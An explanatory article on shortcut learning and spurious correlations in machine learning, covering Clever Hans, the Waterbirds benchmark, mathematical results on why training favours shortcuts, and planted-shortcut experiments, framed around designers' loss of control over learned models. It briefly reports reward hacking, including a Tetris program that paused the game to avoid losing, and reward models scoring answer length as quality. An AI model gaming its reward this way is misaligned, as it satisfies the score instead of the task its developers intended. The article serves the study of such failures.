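# How dataset shortcuts and spurious correlations affect control over learned models

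## What dataset shortcuts are and what it means to control a model

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably in the conditions the designer cares about. A model that depends on a shortcut can do well on ordinary tests and still fail in use, and its designers may not know why.

Clever Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher who exhibited him around Germany in the early twentieth century. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and he appeared to add, divide, read and keep track of the calendar. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, his book on the case, describes how he took the performance apart. He fitted the horse with large blinders and ran 102 tests. In 56 of them Hans could see the questioner, and 89% of his answers were right. In 35 he could not, and he got two right, or 6%. (In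 the other 11 nobody could be sure what he had seen.)

Hans needed to see the questioner's head move. After setting a problem, the questioner unintentionally bent very slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Nobody had to speak the question, and as far as Pfungst could tell, Hans never looked at the objects he was supposed to be counting.

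*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts how machine learning borrowed the phrase "Clever Hans" from animal psychology to describe a model that relies on shortcuts instead of the relevant features. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) mentions one such model, an image classifier that labelled pictures "horse" because of a watermark.

### The basic terms

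The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), who used it to group failures that researchers had been studying separately under names such as dataset bias, covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect. As a toy example, they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network classified new pictures with the same arrangement very well, but when the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned location instead of shape.

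In this example, shape is the **intended feature**, the property the designer wants the model to use. Other papers call it the core, stable or invariant feature. Location is the shortcut, though Geirhos and colleagues also use "shortcut" for the decision rule built on such a feature. The **spurious correlation** is the statistical link in the training data between location and the label "star", which can vanish or reverse in other data. The change from the old corners to the new ones is a **distribution shift**, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later given.

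Ordinary testing misses this sort of failure because developers usually split one dataset at random into a training part and a test part, so any accidental pattern in the data appears in both. At least three rules would have passed such a test on the stars and moons: one based on shape, one based on location, and one that counts white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Distinguishing these rules requires pictures in which shape, location and the number of white pixels are no longer linked.

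"Spurious" has a narrower meaning here than in statistics, where it covers any correlation that does not reflect causation. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey of the field by Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), calls these correlations spurious because they tend to change when real-world data shift. They can still be real. Cows do stand on grass more often than on beaches, so a cow detector that relies on grass will do well until it is given a photo of a cow on a beach. The survey's formal definition is slightly awkward because it describes the spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label. This has to mean non-predictive in general, since the attribute predicts the label very well within the training set.

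Most models learn by **empirical risk minimisation** (ERM), which is the technical name for ordinary training. Given n examples, each an input x with a label y, and a loss function ℓ that measures how bad a prediction is, ERM looks for the model f that minimises the average loss:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x), y)

This quantity is the **training objective**, and it contains no term for which feature the model used. When several rules fit the examples equally well, which one the model learns depends on the method's **inductive bias**, meaning whatever makes the method prefer one of those rules over another. Geirhos and colleagues list four things that shape it: the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation procedure. Models often learn the shortcut because it is the easier pattern to learn.

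### How language models are trained

The same vocabulary applies to language models, although their training has several stages. In **pretraining**, a network learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. This teaches it grammar and facts, along with any other regularity that helps it predict, whether or not anyone wanted it to learn that regularity.

**Post-training** turns the pretrained model into an assistant. It commonly begins with **supervised fine-tuning** (SFT), in which developers continue training the model on example inputs paired with the outputs they want, such as questions with good answers. SFT uses far fewer examples than pretraining, and people choose them, but a feature that happens to accompany the desired outputs can still become a shortcut.

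Developers may then train a **reward model**, which scores outputs. They typically ask human raters which of two answers is better and train the reward model to predict those judgements. If the raters tended to favour long answers, the reward model could learn to use length as a shortcut for quality.

In **reinforcement learning**, a reward function scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The model has no example answers to imitate, so training can reinforce any way of getting a high score. Geirhos and colleagues cite a program that was meant to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game to avoid losing. They count such "reward hacking" as shortcut learning too, because the reward function is the designer's stand-in for the task and contains loopholes.

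### A worked example: Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset in which the shortcut is known exactly. They cut each bird out of its photograph along its outline and pasted it onto a new background. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". In the training set, they placed 95% of the waterbirds on water (ocean or lake) and 95% of the landbirds on land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They placed the remaining 5% of each on the opposite background.

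A **group** is a subset of examples that share a label and a value of the shortcut. Here the shortcut is the background, and its combinations with the label define four groups. Sagawa and colleagues report 4,795 images in total and 56 in the smallest group. *ExMap* (2024), a later paper on the same benchmark, lists all four counts.

| Group | Training images | Share of the set | Accuracy of a background-only rule |
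|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |

A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water, and "landbird" otherwise, is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95.0%. It gets all 240 images in the two small groups wrong. Sagawa and colleagues divided each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds in their test set, where the same rule would be right exactly half the time.

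Researchers report **worst-group accuracy**, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, because average accuracy can hide failures on small groups. For example, a model that misclassified 40% of waterbirds on land and nothing else would lose less than half a percentage point of average accuracy if each group were weighted by its share of the training data.

Real networks fall between the two pure rules. Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train a standard image network that had been pretrained on other pictures. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, weighted by the training proportions and so comparable with the 95% above, while its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. A network that used only the background would have scored zero on that group, so this one had learned something about birds, but not enough to always override the background. When they stopped training after one pass through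 the data, the figures were 93.8% and 6.7%, very close to those of the background-only rule.

Training accuracy did not reveal the problem, because the fully trained network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It had fitted these exceptions without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset with only two labels and one planted shortcut. A detector trained on it has no practical use, but the dataset is useful for research because researchers know the correct labels and what causes the errors. They still use it and have proposed many ways to keep models from relying on the shortcut.

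### Spurious for what purpose?

The judgement that the bird matters and the background does not comes from outside the data. Suppose a second team wants a habitat classifier and receives the same 4,795 images, divided into the same two classes but with the labels renamed "water" and "land". For that team, the background is the intended feature and the bird is the shortcut. The 240 mismatched images are now labelling errors, and it might be sensible to ignore them, since the error rate is only 5%.

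The Waterbirds data do favour the bird, since the labels match the bird in every image and the background in only 95%. A training method can use this difference, but only if it treats the 240 exceptions as evidence about the rule, and not as noise or as items to memorise one by one. The stars and moons data had no exceptions, because shape and location agreed in every training picture. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that no network could infer the difference between the intended solution and the shortcut from such data, and that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

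So the designer has to supply the purpose through the choice of examples, the objective, the architecture or an explicit instruction. Explicit instructions are quite recent. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) tests a model that accepts both images and text on Waterbirds images, and the prompt includes the sentence "Ignore the background for your answer," which someone could write only if they already knew about the background.

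### What it means to control a model

**Controllability** here means the designers' ability to choose which inputs trigger a behaviour, predict where the behaviour will appear, and correct it without causing another fault. People tend to treat these abilities as one, and the example of the horse helps distinguish them.

Von Osten meant the problem he set to determine how many times his horse tapped, but the head movement determined it instead. He had chosen the lessons and the rewards, but not the cue the horse responded to. The designers of a bird classifier who choose the images and labels are in the same position if the network ends up responding to the water in the images.

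Predicting behavior requires correctly identifying what triggers it, and success in one's own tests is weak evidence of having done so. Von Osten believed that Hans could hear his unspoken thoughts. In 20 tests where he had supposedly blocked the sound, 95% of the answers were wrong. In 28 tests where he thought the sound could get through, every answer was right. Pfungst repeated both kinds of test and found that Hans sometimes answered correctly with the sound supposedly blocked. He attributed von Osten's figures to autosuggestion, in which the questioner's own expectations affected the results. A developer who tests a model only on data with the same accidental patterns as the training set has a similar problem.

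Removing a shortcut to correct a model does not give it the intended ability. When blinders removed the horse's cue, it got 6% of its answers right. A repair can also cause another fault, for instance by making a classifier better on waterbirds in forests but worse on ordinary landbirds, which is why the definition includes a condition about this.

A person can have some of these abilities without the others. Once Pfungst knew the signs, he could predict when Hans would fail and make the horse tap any number he liked, but he could not make Hans do arithmetic. He also pointed out that anyone who knew the signs could control the horse's responses. This is worrying for a deployed model, because "anyone" includes people whom the designers never meant to have that control.

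### Four positions on where correction can come from

Researchers disagree about which part of the training process offers a hold on the problem, and their positions lead to different predictions.

One view is that the dataset largely determines a model's behaviour. A model reproduces the regularities in its examples, so the way to change the model is to change the examples, such as by adding waterbirds on land, rebalancing the groups, or editing the backgrounds. Ye and colleagues describe methods of this type as addressing the problem at its source. Collecting more data with the same bias would not be enough, because the larger sample would still contain the shortcut. If this view is right, quite different networks trained on the same images should fail on the same kinds of image.

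Others attribute shortcuts mainly to the training objective. ERM minimises the average loss over all examples, so 56 images out of 4,795 have little effect on it. Sagawa and colleagues propose minimising the loss on the worst group instead. Geirhos and colleagues note that the most common classification loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, which suggests that a different loss might lead it to find the harder one. One can test this position by changing the objective, with the data and network fixed, and checking whether worst-group accuracy rises.

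The stars and moons example suggests that a model's architecture affects which shortcuts it learns. The network that learned location was fully connected, so it had separate weights for every position in the picture. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere, which according to Geirhos and colleagues would have kept it from taking that shortcut. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) reports that in systems that look for unusual inputs, failures came less from the data than from the models' structure, which left them unable to detect the relevant features however much data was available. If architecture has this influence, models with different structures should differ in their shortcuts even when they learn from identical examples.

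The remaining position is that correction works only when the designer has identified the shortcut or has data that expose it, whichever of the other three tools is used. The worst-group objective, for example, requires a group label for every training image, so someone must already have identified the background as a possible shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues also tuned their models on a validation set (held-out images for choosing the training settings) with each kind of bird split evenly between land and water backgrounds. They stress that a typical application would not have such a balanced set, because developers usually draw the validation set from the same skewed data. If this position is right, the gains from better objectives and architectures should shrink or disappear without the group labels and balanced images.

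## Mathematical results on why training favours shortcuts

Mathematical work on shortcuts tries to identify which inductive biases lead training towards them, using models simple enough to solve on paper.

### Models that pass the same test and then differ

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure **underspecified** when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. One of its examples, from epidemiology, has two unknowns, a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of T days. Early in an outbreak, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/T, so early case counts determine only this difference. Both β = 0.5 with T = 4 and β = 0.35 with T = 10 give a growth rate of 0.25 a day.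 But an early case infects 2 other people on average under the first pair of values and 3.5 under the second, so the epidemics end up very different. In the paper's simulation, two fits that matched the early data equally well predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The forecast depended on the value of T at which the fitting started.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports similar behaviour in large neural networks. The researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy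 on ordinary images did not reliably predict how its accuracy on pixelated images would compare with that of the other copies.

Researchers tested for a social shortcut in language by training 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then measured how strongly each version associated professions with women and compared this with the share of workers in each profession who are women. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A developer who trained one version and looked only at its test score would not know how closely its gender associations matched the employment figures.

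D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the training data and the task. A conflict can arise, for example, if doctors have drawn ink around the skin lesions they suspect. The ink may contain information that the photograph of the lesion lacks, so the best predictor on that data would use it, and every copy of the model should make the same mistake. In an underspecified problem, a model that uses the intended feature can score just as well as the others, but the training procedure provides no way to distinguish it from them.

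This explains why identical procedures can give different results, but not why the results lean towards shortcuts. A random choice among equally good models would sometimes favour the intended feature, so explaining a consistent lean requires looking at how training selects a model.

### A shortcut that wins against a perfect feature

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, study a case in which the intended feature is always right. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The shortcut z equals y in 90% of the training examples and −y in the rest. The model receives the vector

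x = [B·z, y, noise]

The first entry of each input is the shortcut multiplied by a constant B greater than 1, a simple stand-in for what experimenters call a feature's availability. The second entry is the label y itself. The rest are random draws from a normal distribution, unrelated to the label. A linear model multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the total. A model that put all its weight on y would be right on every example, whatever happened to the shortcut.

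Puli and colleagues set B = 10, used 300 entries in total and trained on 1,000 examples. They minimised the log-loss (also called cross-entropy), the usual loss for classification, by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. They reversed the correlation in the test data, so that z agreed with y only 10% of the time. The model reached 100% accuracy in training, but its test accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the data. It was right on about 90% of new examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% where it did not. The training loss had fallen to around 10⁻⁹, so the low test accuracy was not due to a failure to minimise the training loss.

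The **margin** of an example is the model's total multiplied by the correct label, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. When some linear model can classify all the training examples correctly, gradient descent on the log-loss converges towards the **max-margin solution**. Up to an overall scale, this is the model with the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Training therefore favours the features that can reach that margin with the smallest weights.

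One can work out the costs by hand. Suppose at first that there are no noise entries and that z always equals y. Every example then imposes the same condition on the weights w_y and w_z:

w_y + 10·w_z ≥ 1

The smallest weights that satisfy the margin constraint are w_z = 10/101 ≈ 0.099 and w_y = 1/101 ≈ 0.0099. The shortcut z supplies 10 × 0.099 = 99% of the margin, because each unit of weight on z adds ten times as much margin as a unit on y. The squared norm (the sum of the squared weights) is about 0.01. Using y alone would require w_y = 1, which gives a squared norm of 1, about a hundred times as large.

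Now add a single exception, an example with z = −y. It imposes a further condition:

w_y − 10·w_z ≥ 1

Adding the two conditions gives w_y ≥ 1, so the solution with the smallest weights is w_y = 1 and w_z = 0. With only these two features, one exception in a thousand would eliminate the shortcut.

The 298 noise entries change this because they let the model memorise the exception. Under the shortcut-heavy weights, the exception has a margin of 0.0099 − 0.99 = −0.98, so it needs another 1.98 to reach a margin of 1. The model can gain this by putting small weights on the noise entries, in proportion to their values in that example. The squared length of this noise pattern is about 298, so the extra weights add 1.98²/298 ≈ 0.013 to the sum of squared weights. The total is then about 0.01 + 0.013 = 0.023, compared with 1 for using y.

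This calculation ignores how the noise weights shift the margins of the other 999 examples. Each shift is random, typically around 0.115, and the worst-affected example loses roughly 0.37. Multiplying all the weights by 1.6 would repair every margin and bring the total to about 0.06, still far below 1. A more serious problem is that the published run had about 100 exceptions, and memorising them at 0.013 each would push the total above 1. The calculation shows how memorising can require smaller weights than learning the right rule, but it does not by itself account for that run.

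### The max-margin and uniform-margin theorems

Puli and colleagues prove a general version for n training examples, k exceptions and d entries. With probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the max-margin solution satisfies B·w_z > w_y, meaning that it depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature. This holds under four conditions:

- n is large enough;
- k is below n/10;
- d is at least C₁·k·log(3n);
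- B is greater than C₂·√(d/k).

C₁ and C₂ are constants that the proof shows to exist, without giving convenient values.

Like the hand calculation, the proof builds the noise weights by adding up the noise patterns of the exceptions, each multiplied by its label. The margins of the exceptions then grow in proportion to d, while the random disturbance to the other examples grows only as √d. With enough noise entries, a model can therefore fit the exceptions without misclassifying the rest.

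The memorised patterns are useless on new exceptions, where the theorem implies that accuracy is at most 50%. The Waterbirds network had a similar gap in accuracy between its training images and new ones.

Many researchers have blamed shortcuts partly on overparameterisation, meaning that a model has more adjustable weights than training examples. Puli and colleagues show that models can learn shortcuts without it. Their theorem also covers models with fewer weights than examples, provided exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, and the model in their experiment had 300 weights for 1,000 examples. Making a model smaller therefore does not guarantee that it will avoid shortcuts.

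If the dataset grows while d stays fixed and the exceptions remain a fixed share of the data, k·log(3n) eventually becomes too large for the theorem to apply. For the published run, k·log(3n) is roughly 800, so whether 300 entries are enough depends on the unspecified C₁. The run is therefore best treated as separate experimental evidence. Puli and colleagues also observed shortcut dependence in neural networks and in models trained with a penalty on large weights, but the theorem concerns linear models.

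Their other theorem describes a solution that avoids the shortcut. Suppose that d is less than n and that a linear model gives every training example exactly the same positive margin b. Then its weights must be [0, b, 0, …, 0], with everything on the intended feature. In the two-feature example, w_y + 10·w_z and w_y − 10·w_z can both equal b only if w_z = 0. Noise weights cannot rescue the shortcut because there are more examples than weights, so a pattern that corrects the exceptions throws other margins off. (Strictly, the training set must contain at least one exception, but with 1,000 examples and a 90% correlation the chance of having none is below 10⁻⁴⁵.)

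The max-margin solution only has to make every margin at least 1, so the margins can be unequal. Puli and colleagues therefore designed loss functions that push all margins towards the same value. The theorem does not show that training a deep network with such a loss will reach the uniform-margin solution.

Puli and colleagues' method also relies on the intended feature fitting every label. This suits the bird classifier, but a team that wanted a habitat classifier from the same data would also get a bird classifier, because the method looks for whatever fits every label uniformly. Its inductive bias matches one common type of task, but the designer still has to know that the task is of that type.

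### The cost of describing a rule

In the linear model, memorising worked because there were few exceptions to memorise. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) offer a more general way to measure how much information a rule and its exceptions require. They imagine sending a dataset's labels to someone who already has the inputs. The sender first describes a rule for predicting the labels, then sends the information needed to correct its predictions. A more accurate rule may take longer to describe, but its predictions need less correction.

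For a dataset of N examples, the part of the expected cost that differs between rules is

cost = L + N·D

L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. D is the average number of extra bits needed to encode each label using the rule's probabilities instead of the true ones. A rule that gives the correct label a probability of 50% uses 1 bit for that label, while one that gives it 99% uses about 0.015 bits. The theory treats a neural network as if it chose the rule that needs the fewest bits in total.

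An illustrative case has three rules: a shortcut that is short but inaccurate, an intended rule that is longer and more accurate, and an environment-specific rule that is longer still and fits the training distribution exactly. An **environment** is a set of conditions under which some of the data arose, such as one hospital or one camera. The environment-specific rule identifies which environment an example came from and uses whatever correlations hold there, so it may fail in a new one.

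| Rule | L (bits) | D (bits per label) | Cost at N = 1,000 | Cost at N = 10,000 | Cost at N = 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 | 0.3 | 400 | 3,100 | 60,100 |
| Intended | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1,050 | 1,500 | 11,000 |
| Environment-specific | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The intended rule overtakes the shortcut when 100 + 0.3N = 1,000 + 0.05N, which gives N = 3,600. The environment-specific rule overtakes the intended one when 1,000 + 0.05N = 5,000, which gives N = 80,000. Between these two sizes the intended rule has the lowest total. More data of the same kind therefore helps at first, because the shortcut's errors add up. It can later do harm, because the intended rule's errors also add up, until a rule that learns the peculiarities of each environment has the lowest total.

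Collecting more data with the same bias doesn't help if the shortcut makes no more errors than the intended rule, as with the stars and moons, because training then favours the shortcut at every N. If the data contain exceptions to the shortcut, a larger sample contains more of them, and training can eventually favour a more complicated rule. This switch takes fewer examples when the shortcut is less reliable. In the example above, raising the shortcut's D from 0.3 to 0.5 would move the first crossing from 3,600 examples to 2,000.

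Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits, training networks to tell small digits from large ones, with digit shape as the intended feature. They added a colour correlated with the label as an easy shortcut, and small watermarks drawn from a different bank for each environment as a complicated one. To estimate L for a feature, they trained networks on data in which only that feature predicted the label, and measured the extra loss the networks accumulated before learning it. They then trained new networks on the full data at many dataset sizes and recorded when the networks switched from one feature to another. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. In the watermark experiments, reliance on digit shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes and then declined, as the theory predicts.

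Since L comes from how quickly networks learn a feature, "simple" here means "quick to learn". The theory therefore explains less than it might seem to, though it is still informative that measurements of features in isolation predict which one a network will rely on when both are available. Real networks also switch between features gradually, because they can use two at once, whereas the theory considers only rules that use separate sets of features. To find the safe range of N, a designer would need L and D for each rule, and would therefore have to identify the shortcuts first.

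### Learning the shortcut first

Training changes a neural network's weights step by step rather than comparing finished rules, and the features the network learns early affect what it learns later. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse this process in a small nonlinear network.

The inputs are lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) function. Neither number alone gives any information about the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut, which the network can use directly. It equals the label in all but a share λ of examples. The remaining numbers are random.

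The network has two layers of weights and learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a batch of examples instead of the whole dataset. Every step uses fresh examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as d grows, the network's accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and to 0% on the exceptions. This happens even when training lasts about as long as the same kind of network would need to learn XOR without a shortcut.

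At the start, the shortcut and the XOR feature both grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a head start that increases with d. The log-loss gives little weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently. Once the shortcut lets the network classify most of the data confidently, those examples contribute almost nothing to further learning, and the XOR feature nearly stops growing. Examples where the shortcut fails still weaken it, but there are too few of them to reverse the process.

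The proof requires the share of exceptions, λ, to shrink towards zero faster than 1/log(d) as the inputs get longer. If λ stays constant, the shortcut eventually overshoots and begins to shrink, which gives the network a chance to learn XOR. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw this in simulations with 100-number inputs when λ was large enough, although the network did not forget the shortcut. They proved the crossover only for an idealised single unit. There, the XOR feature grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ), which is about 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so catching up would take more than four times as long with the rarer exceptions.

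*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) reaches an apparently opposite conclusion, that gradient descent on the whole dataset favours the shortcut, while SGD with small batches favours the intended feature. It treats training examples as players in a game, each of which can push the network towards one feature or the other. Random variation between batches can move the population of players out of the state in which the shortcut dominates. In the paper's experiments with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced dependence on the shortcut, while random noise in the images increased it.

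The two results can both be right. LaBonte and Muthukumar assume batches so large that random differences between them hardly matter, which removes the effect that Li and colleagues rely on. They also use the log-loss, whereas the game analysis uses squared error. Li and colleagues also assume that the network already contains separate parts for the shortcut and the intended feature, so their theorems cover only what happens after a good deal of learning. Together, the papers suggest that batch size is worth testing as a means of control, but neither shows that small batches will remove a shortcut from a large network.

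### Shortcuts that remain in the network

A network that has learned the intended feature may still keep the shortcut. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied this with artificial tasks in *Complexity Matters*. In one task, the intended feature was the product of ten numbers, each +1 or −1, and the shortcut was the product of four others. The two products agreed in 90% of examples. Products of more numbers are harder for a network to learn, so the researchers could vary the complexity of each feature separately from the strength of the correlation.

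Simpler shortcuts and stronger correlations both delayed learning of the intended feature. Shortcuts nearly as complicated as the intended feature still caused some delay. The delay changed little with correlation strength up to a threshold, then rose sharply. Even at 99% agreement, the network eventually learned the intended feature completely. However, it had an unlimited supply of new examples, unlike a network trained with only 56 examples of waterbirds on land. When Qiu and colleagues limited the data, the slower learning led to worse final performance.

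To find out which features the network had kept, they froze every layer except the last and retrained that layer on data in which the shortcut and the label were independent. This tests whether the network still represents a feature, regardless of whether its original output depended on it. The network still represented the shortcut after learning the intended feature. Different groups of neurons represented the two features, and the original last layer continued to give weight to the shortcut neurons, especially when the shortcut was strongly correlated with the label.

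A repair can stop a model's output from depending on a shortcut without removing the shortcut from the network. Qiu and colleagues found that retraining the last layer on balanced data worked mainly by reducing the weights on the shortcut neurons. This correction is fairly precise, but someone has to know what the shortcut is to build the balanced data.

Some other methods try to avoid this requirement by training a first model and treating the examples it gets wrong early on as likely exceptions to the shortcut. They assume that the model learns the shortcut before the intended feature. Qiu and colleagues constructed a case in which both features consisted of a series of steps, each building on the last, and the network learned parts of both at the same time. Methods that relied on the shortcut being learned first could then fail completely. The evidence comes mostly from small networks,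 with proofs for a version of the XOR problem, although Qiu and colleagues report similar patterns on Waterbirds and other image datasets.

### When the data cannot identify the intended feature

All of these analyses begin with someone specifying which feature is intended. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) examine whether a learning method could discover this for itself. They consider data from several environments and call a feature invariant if it directly causes the label, because its relation to the label then stays the same when other things change. A shortcut's relation to the label can vary between environments. The question is whether a method could use this variation without a record of which environment each example came from.

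Lin and colleagues show with a small example that it cannot do so in general. The example has two binary features, X₁ and X₂, and a binary label, with half the data from each of two environments. The table gives two accounts of how the data arose, with the percentage of examples in which each feature matches the label.

| Account | Feature | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
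| X₁ is invariant | X₁ | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| X₁ is invariant | X₂ | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| X₂ is invariant | X₁ | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| X₂ is invariant | X₂ | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The pooled columns and the full joint distribution are identical under the two accounts. In both, the two features match the label together in 63.75% of examples, only X₁ matches in 11.25%, only X₂ matches in 21.25%, and neither matches in 3.75%. A method given only the pooled data must therefore treat the two cases alike, and its answer will be wrong in at least one of them. More data would only make the estimates of these four percentages more accurate. With environment labels, the answer is obvious from the table.

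Lin and colleagues then generalise the example by proving that, for any pooled distribution of this type, another process exists that produces the same distribution but has different invariant features. The theorem does not depend on the size or architecture of the model, so it is broader than the results about linear models and two-layer networks. A method can still succeed on some datasets when its inductive bias happens to suit the task, and they think this explains the good results reported for some methods.

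They demonstrated this with two datasets of coloured digits. In one, shape was the invariant feature and colour was the shortcut, and in the other the roles were reversed. EIIL, a method that tries to infer the environments from a first model's behaviour, scored 67.2% on test data when shape was invariant and 17.8% when colour was. Ordinary empirical risk minimisation (ERM) scored 14.5% when shape was invariant and 80.1% when colour was. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that support the same best classifier in every environment, scored 66.4% and 84.7% respectively, but it was given the true environment labels.

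Lin and colleagues prove that their method can recover the invariant features without full environment labels by using an additional variable, such as when or where each example was collected. Once the invariant features are known, this variable must provide no further information about the label. It must also allow the data to be divided so that each shortcut's relation to the label differs between the parts. Their guarantees cover selecting features from a list and some linear transformations of the input, but not the general nonlinear features that deep networks learn.

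The researchers tested the new method on recognising smiling in photographs of celebrities, where they had made smiling correlate with gender. In the worst test environment, ERM scored 47.6% and IRM, which had the gender labels, scored 75.0%. The new method did not have those labels. It scored 47.6% with one other annotation, such as whether the person was young, 63.5% with four, and 67.3% with seven.

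Some additional variables help more than others. When Lin and colleagues classified land types from satellite data, training outside Africa and testing on Africa, using location as the additional variable gave 66.1% accuracy and using climate measurements gave 62.5%. They attribute the difference to climate itself helping to predict land type, which violates the requirement that the variable add no information about the label. A designer cannot confirm in advance from the data alone that a variable meets this requirement, because the requirement refers to the invariant features that the method is supposed to find.

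## Experiments with deliberately planted shortcuts

Researchers plant shortcuts to test whether larger networks behave like the small models in these proofs. They add a cue to the training data, choose how often it agrees with the right answer, and train the model. Then they move or remove only the cue in the test data, so any change in the model's answers is due to the cue.

Removing a cue tests whether the model can do the task without it, as Pfungst's blinders did with the horse. Moving the cue to a wrong answer tests whether the model follows the cue when it conflicts with the task. A model can do well without the cue and still follow it whenever it is present, so a developer who only removed the cue would miss the problem. Researchers usually also train a control model on the same data without the cue, since a misplaced cue might mislead even a model that never learned to rely on it.

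### Digits joined to photographs

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built images from two halves, a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset and a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. Every image in the first class paired a zero with a car, and every image in the second paired a one with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, although cars and trucks are harder to tell apart than zeros and ones. One standard network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

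The researchers trained four standard image networks on the joined images. To see which half a network used, they replaced the digit in each test image with a random one from any class, then did the same with the photographs. All four networks depended entirely on the digits. Replacing the photographs did not change the networks' answers or noticeably change the scores behind them. The networks were as confident about a zero joined to a truck as about a zero joined to a car, so a monitor for unusually low confidence would have missed the mismatch.

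Using only the digits was a good strategy on these data because it gave 100% accuracy. Shah and colleagues therefore also built an artificial dataset in which the simple feature was less accurate than the alternatives. Each input was a list of numbers. A single cut-off on the first number gave the right class 95% of the time. Each of the other numbers predicted the class perfectly, but the classes alternated across seven bands of its values, so a rule based on that number needed six cut-offs.

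Networks trained without the first number reached 100% accuracy on new examples. Including that number, an inferior feature, lowered accuracy to about 95% even on ordinary test data, and randomising it then lowered accuracy to 50%. Shah and colleagues tried many combinations of learning rate, batch size and two other training settings, but none fixed this, so the benefit that Li and colleagues found from small batches does not extend to every dataset. The max-margin explanation for linear models does not directly apply to these networks either, because using the other features would have given them a larger margin.

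Two common ways to make networks more reliable also failed. Combining several independently trained networks left the group dependent on the same simple feature. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause mistakes, did not make it use the complicated features. As with the horse, someone who knew the cue could control the answers. Shah and colleagues disrupted a network trained on the joined images by adding one small, fixed pattern to every image, and 99.3% of that pattern's strength was in the digit half.

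*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports a similar reliance on digits in smaller networks, and longer training did not reduce it.

The networks may still have been able to learn from the photographs. In a doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained a four-layer network on the joined images. After ordinary training, it behaved as Shah and colleagues had found. When Yunis swapped the zeros and ones but kept the labels, the network got nearly every answer wrong, while swapping the cars and trucks made no difference.

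Yunis then used a singular value decomposition, which breaks a layer's weights into separate directions and ranks them by strength. In the first layer, the two strongest directions acted as digit detectors. Yunis recorded the top three directions in every layer, then trained a new network, removing those directions from its weights and from every training step. Each further round removed three more directions per layer. In the later rounds, swapping the cars and trucks caused errors on at least 60% of the images, so these networks relied heavily on the photographs.

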